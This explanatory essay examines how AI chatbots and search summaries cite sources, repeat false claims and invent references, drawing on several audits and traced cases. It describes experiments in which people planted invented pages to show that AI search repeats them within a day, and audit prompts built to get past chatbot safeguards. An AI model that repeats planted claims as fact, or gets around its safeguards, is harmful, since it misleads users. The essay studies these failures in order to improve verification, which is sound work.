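In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined the sources behind answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat. In the second half of 2025, they gave the assistants 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They reworded the claims to make the original fact-checks harder to find, but 89% of the chats with the two OpenAI models still cited at least one fact-checking site.

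Source ratings came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Among rated sources, the average share with high credibility ranged from 71% for GPT-5 to 86% for Perplexity. The average share with low credibility ranged from 0.7% for Perplexity to 2.3% for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o's share rose to about 4.6% on claims about the war in Ukraine. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, so even with a small share of unreliable sources, 15% of its chats contained at least one disinformation source.

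The researchers also varied the user's attitude, presenting the user in some prompts as a fact-checker testing the claim and in others as a believer seeking support for it. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources was 1.8% with the fact-checker prompts and 2.7% with the believer prompts, but the margins of error overlap, and Perplexity's share was slightly lower with the believer prompts. Framing may matter, but its effect on source quality in this test was small.

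The last step measured groundedness, or faithfulness, which is the share of an answer's factual statements that its cited pages support. A Llama model judged each statement against extracts from those pages. Average groundedness ranged from 74% for Qwen Chat to 86% for Perplexity.

An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false, because faithfulness only measures whether the answer matches the cited page. A verifier that cites the local-history site for a footbridge's opening in 1894 is faithful to its source and wrong by 45 years. Citing a highly rated outlet doesn't rule out such errors. If three respected newspapers reprint the press release that promises 1,200 jobs instead of 120, an answer that cites them would get full marks for credibility and groundedness. Vykopal and colleagues didn't score whether the assistants' verdicts were right.

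A true answer can also lack support from the sources it links to. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, measured how often this happens in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. It ran 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA. According to Search Engine Land, the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But among the right answers, the share that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reports. In February, only 39% of the Overviews were both right and fully supported.

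The standard is strict, since an Overview with the right answer and one unsupported aside fails it. Oumi also assumed that Gemini had used only the linked passages and the pages' titles and addresses. The data can't show whether Gemini used other parts of the pages, which may contain some of the missing support, or answered from its training data, in which case the links suggest an outside check that never took place.

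AI models also did the grading. GPT-5 judged whether answers were right, and Oumi's own detector judged whether the sources supported them. People checked only a small sample. The post presenting the results also advertises Oumi's detector and platform. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for.

### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests chatbots on ten false claims circulating in the news at the time. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes a rise in repeated falsehoods to the spread of live search, which led chatbots to stop declining questions. The table also includes July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunking rates for the two Augusts were calculated by subtracting the other two categories from 100%.

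| Response | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled over the year, but the share of debunkings rose too. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose much less, from 26% to 35%. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had meanwhile given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. The audit can't show how much each change contributed.

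The jump from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025 is almost as large as the rise over the whole year, and the choice of claims could easily produce a swing of that size. According to Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false*, a Romanian news report on the audit, the testers wrote three prompts per claim: one that was neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot's score rests on 30 answers covering ten claims, so Claude's 10% in August 2025 means three false answers. A single claim that fooled every chatbot on every prompt would add 10 points to the overall rate. The third of the prompts that tried to get around safeguards tested resistance to misuse, which is a different task from checking a claim.

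NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the January 2026 rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots. The sets of claims are small and changing, so this is not a clear sign of improvement. NewsGuard, which selects the claims and scores the answers, also has a commercial interest because it sells tests of this kind to AI companies.

A newer experiment is more favourable to chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the team put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

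NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine needed only one accurate link to pass. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so their advantage probably came from how they weighed what they found. Independence requires tracing claims to a root source. ChatGPT did this when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, replying that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

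The AI summaries on search pages did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's, when they appeared, usually failed to do so. Google replied that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

### Claims with few independent pages

Perplexity cited the most credible sources in the test by Vykopal and colleagues. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, however, it repeated false claims in 47% of its answers, the second-worst result, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The two tests used different prompts, scoring and claims. Vykopal and colleagues mostly chose long-standing claims with published corrections, whereas NewsGuard used stories that were still spreading.

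According to Mediafax, the weak points NewsGuard identified include breaking news and "data voids", subjects on which only malicious sources have published anything. Counting pages does not help in a data void. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network runs about 150 sites, and six of the ten chatbots repeated an invented quotation that the network had spread.

In the study by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o without search failed to give a correct verdict with sound reasoning on 80% of claims from local stories, compared with 39% of those from national and international ones. Most of the failures were probably abstentions. Yao and colleagues think that national events are better represented in the training data, which is plausible. But they don't report the same comparison with search, so these figures measure what the model remembers, not what is available on the web.

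The test by Vykopal and colleagues included web search. For all four assistants, credible sources supported a smaller share of statements about local claims than about any other topic. For GPT-5, the share was 64% for local claims and 82% for health claims. Some of this gap may arise because small local papers are less likely to have a credibility rating, however careful their reporting.

Sparse coverage also makes an empty search weaker evidence that a claim is false. Suppose, hypothetically, that 99% of true national events have a web page and 95% of false claims have none. If a search finds nothing about a claim that started at even odds, the probability that it is true falls to about 1%. If only half of true local events have a page, the same empty search lowers the probability to 34%. A verifier that treats the two cases alike will reject true claims about village fairs and council votes.

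Independent pages can also be scarcer in some languages. In NewsGuard's seven-language audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims or gave no answer more than half of the time in Russian and Chinese. State control of the media in those languages is a likely cause, though the audit didn't isolate its effect.

None of these audits varies the number of independent pages while holding the claim fixed. An audit could do this by giving a verifier the same claim every day from its first appearance and recording when the first independent report and the first fact-check enter the results. Sometimes one page is enough, as with the conspiracy theories that Mike Caulfield, a digital-literacy researcher at the University of Washington, described to NPR. The only existing correction was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it.

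## Traced cases of false claims that gained citations

A single page can be enough to spread a false claim or correct one. Journalists and researchers have traced a few false claims from an early appearance, through the pages that repeated them, to the answers of AI systems. Dated records support some of the steps they describe, but other steps are guesses about who copied whom.

### A wrong year on Wikipedia

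Munroe's word "citogenesis", from a comic of 16 November 2011, is a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of biological cells. Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, went through every stage of the process:

1. In 2009 someone added 1991 to the article as the watch's release year. The correct year is 1989.
2. In 2011 the BBC published an article that also gave 1991.
3. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989 to people who asked. But Wikipedia's editors normally treat the BBC as reliable, so the wrong year was difficult to remove.
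4. In 2019 the American television station KSNV reported the case as an example of citogenesis. Only then did 1989 return to the article, with KSNV's report as the citation.

The only inferred link is that the BBC's writer took the year from Wikipedia. If that is right, the BBC article added no evidence, yet it outweighed confirmation from people with direct knowledge.

Comparing the date of a claim with the date of its source doesn't always reveal circular sourcing. In 2007 someone added to Wikipedia's article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". The sentence disappeared in 2010 and returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. Anyone who compared only the 2011 and 2015 dates would conclude that the source came first. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit, which was possible because Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of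 its articles. Most websites don't, so the histories of the AI cases have more gaps.

### An update that Google never made

Google occasionally makes large changes, called core updates, to how it ranks pages. In *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, who specializes in getting pages to rank well (search engine optimization, or SEO), describes asking Perplexity for the latest SEO news. Perplexity's answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that rewarded deeper expertise.

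Google's supposed "Perspectives" core update did not exist. Ray knew this because Google hadn't named a core update in years and already used the name for a search feature. Specialists also discuss every core update, so she would have received many messages about a real one. Getting none was good evidence that the update wasn't real.

Perplexity cited two pages, both on SEO agency blogs and both, in Ray's judgment, written by AI. She also found the story on other sites. Ray documented the answer, its two citations and the other pages, but not where the story began. Her "working theory" is that an AI system made up the update in one article, sites that generate content automatically copied it, and more sites copied those until the update had enough citations for AI search to treat it as fact.

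This is plausible, though she hasn't identified the first article. By Dong and colleagues' reasoning, a mistake as specific as a named update in a named month suggests a common source, which could be a model rather than a page. Two agencies that asked the same model for an article about September's update might both have received "Perspectives", since Google had already used the name. In that case neither blog copied the other, but their agreement still wouldn't be evidence for the claim.

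According to Ray, ChatGPT and Google's AI search products were still describing the update's effects in 2026. Her prompts named the update, so they probably favoured pages that mention it, much as Luna's query about PayPal favoured pages about Alex Chriss. When she pressed further, a model seemed to identify the update as nonexistent. Her account doesn't establish whether the later answers came from the same two blogs, from other copies or from training data.

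In January 2026, Ray ran a test in which the origin of the false claim is certain. She published an AI-generated article on her own site about another invented core update. The article said that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews confirmed the update, although no other site had reported it. When asked about the pizza, the Overview linked her joke to real problems Google had with pizza-related searches in 2024. This made the story look better supported, but those problems were not evidence that the update existed.

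ChatGPT also repeated the story, but added that the announcement didn't match Google's formal communications. That check was useful because only Google knows directly whether it changed its rankings.

Ray deleted the article when people told her they had seen it in news feeds and on sites that copy pages automatically, but other sites had already covered it. Deleting a root source doesn't delete its copies, and a verifier that later finds only the copies lacks the easiest way to discover that they share an origin.

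### A hot-dog contest and its debunking

Ray's site ranks well in her field, so she wondered whether its standing explained the result. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the same thing on a personal site with little traffic. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote a page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place.

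Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that the author made the page in 20 minutes in February 2026 and cited nothing. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the invented ranking. Each step is documented, from the author's own account of making up the ranking to the AI answers that repeated it.

The page was very weak evidence, even for a reader with no reason to suspect a joke. A person would probably rank himself first on his own website whether or not he was the best, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. No other source contradicted him, either. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that the Google search trend for the subject is a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. Google made a similar point to the BBC. It blamed "data voids" and said it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in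 such cases.

According to the BBC article that Ray quotes, Anthropic's Claude "wasn't fooled". Claude may have found the page and judged it unreliable, or its search may never have returned the page, in which case the result doesn't show that Claude weighed its sources.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to fool a chatbot with a page that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot continued to name Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his claim now appeared on his own site, in a few blog posts and in his BBC article, which repeated it to explain that it was false. Nobody tested this guess by removing the BBC article. If he is right, the chatbot counted a debunking as support. A verifier that matches a claim to pages containing the same words could make this error with any widely corrected myth.

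A claim in Germain's interview also seems to have become stronger as it was repeated. He says that when people look for the best product, ChatGPT cites a blog post in which a company ranks itself first in about 44% of cases. Search Engine Journal, describing what appears to be the same study by the SEO software company Ahrefs, says that lists of the "best" something made up nearly 44% of the pages ChatGPT cited, including lists where companies ranked themselves first.

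### ChatGPT and an encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia looks like a reference work, unlike the obscure blogs retrieved in these cases. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, all of which its model Grok had generated or rewritten, according to Search Engine Journal.

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, cited Grokipedia in some answers. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, these included answers about the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and about the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in the libel trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* reports that the model cited Grokipedia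 nine times across more than a dozen queries and repeated stronger claims about MTN-Irancell's links to the government.

In the tests, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia, another company's AI-written encyclopedia, nine times in a dozen or so queries. The citations came selectively on obscure or sensitive subjects, so they don't give a general rate for ChatGPT. A citation of Grokipedia also doesn't mean that the answer was false. Showing circularity would also require tracing where Grok got each claim.

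Some Grokipedia articles are copies of Wikipedia articles, so a verifier that found the same date in both encyclopedias would seem to have two sources when it had one. Others are new text with citations that can't support it. Grokipedia's entry on the singer Feist stated that her father died in May 2021 and cited a magazine article from 2017. Even if the date is correct, a 2017 article can't be evidence for it, and a verifier could notice this from the dates alone.

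Musk said he wanted Grok to research the rest of the internet and correct Wikipedia's articles. That research could draw on AI-written blogs like those that invented the Google update, so a claim could pass from a model to a blog, then to Grokipedia, and then to a chatbot's answer. Nobody has documented a claim that took this path. OpenAI told the Guardian that its search draws on a broad range of sources and applies safety filters against links associated with severe harms, but such filters wouldn't remove a harmless-looking page with a wrong date.

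### References to papers that don't exist

Academic references are easier to check than most claims, because a paper with a given title either exists or doesn't. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software looked for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and flagged 2,530 citations without a close match. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed that 739, in 604 papers, were invalid.

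Of the invalid citations, 603 were untraceable and 136 gave wrong details for a real work. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Xu and colleagues suspect that AI writing tools are the cause but state that their data don't establish this. People also published references to non-existent papers before chatbots were common. One of the untraceable references, in a 2022 conference paper, was to an article that never appeared in the cited proceedings.

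In the error that spread furthest, 16 papers cited a real paper, AugMix, under a title ending in "under data shift", words the real title doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues found that the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, returned this wrong title, and they think it may be the source. If it is, the error probably reached the 16 papers separately from OpenReview, rather than being copied from one paper to the next. In another case, the researchers found that one prominent paper gave wrong details for a work and later papers copied them. In their survey, 39 of 94 researchers admitted pasting references into their papers without checking them.

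A much larger study found a higher rate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They measured the share of titles that had no database match before language models were in wide use, and attributed the later increase to hallucination, a model's invention of false information. For example, if 10 references in 1,000 had no match before and 14 have none now, the estimate is 4 in 1,000, but the method can't identify which 4.

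By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% to 1.91% of references were hallucinated, depending on the archive. Zhao and colleagues project 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend to August continued. The 739 invalid citations that Xu and colleagues confirmed are only about 0.03% of those they checked. Part of the gap is expected because the conferences they studied are selective, most of the papers predate the rise, and people had to confirm each case. The higher estimate also assumes that language models caused the whole increase in unmatched references. In support of this, fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44.

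Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review.

Publication then creates new evidence that the invented paper exists. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, builds records from the reference lists of papers as well as from the papers themselves, so a title can have a record even if nobody has seen the work. Xu and colleagues describe an article on detecting hardware tampering that was cited in a 2024 security paper but exists only as such a record. Its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. Zhao and colleagues found that such records have increased steeply since 2024.

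As their last check, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar returned a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. This rule is sensible for old or obscure works that no database holds, but it could also accept invented references that several papers have copied. If a model invented 100 titles and several papers copied five of them, the check could accept those five as real and count only the other 95 as invented. The check is most likely to miss the invented references that have spread most, so the estimate is probably too low for the cases that matter to circularity. An AI verifier that looked up references in Google Scholar could make the same mistake.

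Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn references that today's models invented, since developers often train on the same open archives that hold the papers citing them. This is an inference from how developers collect training data, and the study didn't test any model for it.

### A phrase found in both models and papers

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a better candidate for an error that a model and the web share. No such technique exists. One publisher corrected the phrase in a paper to "scanning electron microscopy", a standard way to image surfaces. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that covers withdrawn research, reported that nearly two dozen papers contained the phrase or a close variant. A Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym had pointed out the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of published papers.

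One of two explanations for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" comes from Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers. He noticed a 1959 article in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that read straight across the page would join them. He speculated that an AI model had learned the phrase from such a scan and put it into machine-generated text, which other papers then plagiarized.

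The other explanation involves translation. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and most of the papers Magazinov found had authors in Iran. Retraction Watch's follow-up, *Was nonsense ‘vegetative electron microscopy’ phrase a Farsi typo?*, raised the possibility that a typing error, rather than AI, produced the phrase.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, combine the two. They found the column error in scans of two 1950s papers, and the phrase itself in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, where they attribute it to translation. Both Iranian papers predate GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so GPT-3 can't have started the error.

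To find out which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", researchers gave each model passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, now several generations old, still produced it. The researchers concluded from what is known about each model's training data that Common Crawl was the most likely source. As Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out, many companies train on that archive, which could explain why models from rival developers share the error.

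This is good evidence that the models had absorbed the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they got it, because GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2 and would have retained more rare phrases from any training text. Completing a passage from a faulty paper also does not show that a model would call the technique real if asked, because training rewards reproducing a document's next words accurately even when the document is wrong.

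The step from models back to papers is the least certain. Snoswell and colleagues observe that the phrase became more common in the 2020s, as language models spread. But translation software could have kept making the Farsi error, and authors could have copied the phrase from one another. Nobody has shown that a particular author got the phrase from a particular model.

If the combined account is right, a scanning fault and a misplaced dot independently produced the same nonsense. Under Dong and colleagues' method, such a rare shared mistake would count as strong evidence of copying, and that inference would usually be correct. But millions of scanned pages and translated papers can be expected to produce a few coincidences.

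A 2024 paper on bacterial cellulose, published in an Elsevier journal, used the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Elsevier first told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief accepted it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues. Until then, a verifier could have found both the phrase in a peer-reviewed journal and an official explanation of its meaning.

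### Which route each case took

Calling all of these cases "loops" hides differences in what went wrong. The table records separately whether an AI system retrieved the claim, whether repetitions of the claim came to count as support for it, and whether a model had already learned it.

| Case | AI system retrieved it | Repetitions became support | Model had learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casio release year | No AI involved | Yes | No AI involved |
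| "Perspectives" update | Yes | Probably | Unknown |
| Ray's invented update | Yes | No, one page was enough | No, the page was too new |
| Hot-dog contest | Yes | Not at first, possibly later | No, the page was too new |
| Grokipedia citations | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Non-existent references | Not tested | Yes, as Google Scholar records | Possible, not tested |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Not tested | Unclear | Yes |

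Most of the AI cases are retrieval failures. Search Engine Journal stresses that nobody retrained the models between the publication of the false pages and the answers. This is certain for the two planted pages, which were about a day old. In these cases, the page did not confirm anything the model had already learned. Judging sources better, or declining to answer from a single unsupported page, could have prevented the error.

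The non-existent references are closer to citogenesis, because repeating a title creates the record that later seems to verify it. Judging the quality of each page wouldn't help much, since the papers that repeat the reference may be otherwise sound. A verifier would have to look for the cited paper itself.

The microscopy phrase is the only case with good evidence that an error appears both in models and in published papers. Even in that case, the researchers tested what models had learned, not what a verifier would conclude after a search. It is too late to use the phrase for that test, because a search today would probably return articles explaining that it is nonsense, including those by the people who traced it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that removing every document with the phrase from the training data would remove these corrections too.

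### Errors that nobody noticed

Cases like these can't show how often false claims gain citations, because people report the falsehoods that AI systems repeat and rarely write about the ones they reject. Germain's article would read much the same whether chatbots had rejected 10 planted stories or 10,000 before accepting his. The one rejection recorded here, Claude's, is known only because two other companies' systems had failed. Notopoulos's unsuccessful attempt doesn't count as a rejection of false information, because the chatbot repeated an older falsehood instead of hers.

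Other errors go unreported because nobody recognizes them. Ray spotted the invented update because she knew the field, and she describes a client who unknowingly passed on false information from an AI-written blog. The Casio error was traceable because somebody knew the right year and Wikipedia kept its old versions. An invented market day in a small village has no such informed reader or saved history to expose it. The known cases could therefore overstate how easily AI systems accept falsehoods and greatly understate how many they have accepted.

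Planting many invented claims and recording every acceptance and rejection would give an acceptance rate. Ray's deleted article shows the risk of doing this on the open web, where other sites can copy the claims before the experiment ends. Using a private copy of a search index would prevent that, but it would also exclude the copying that turns one false page into several.
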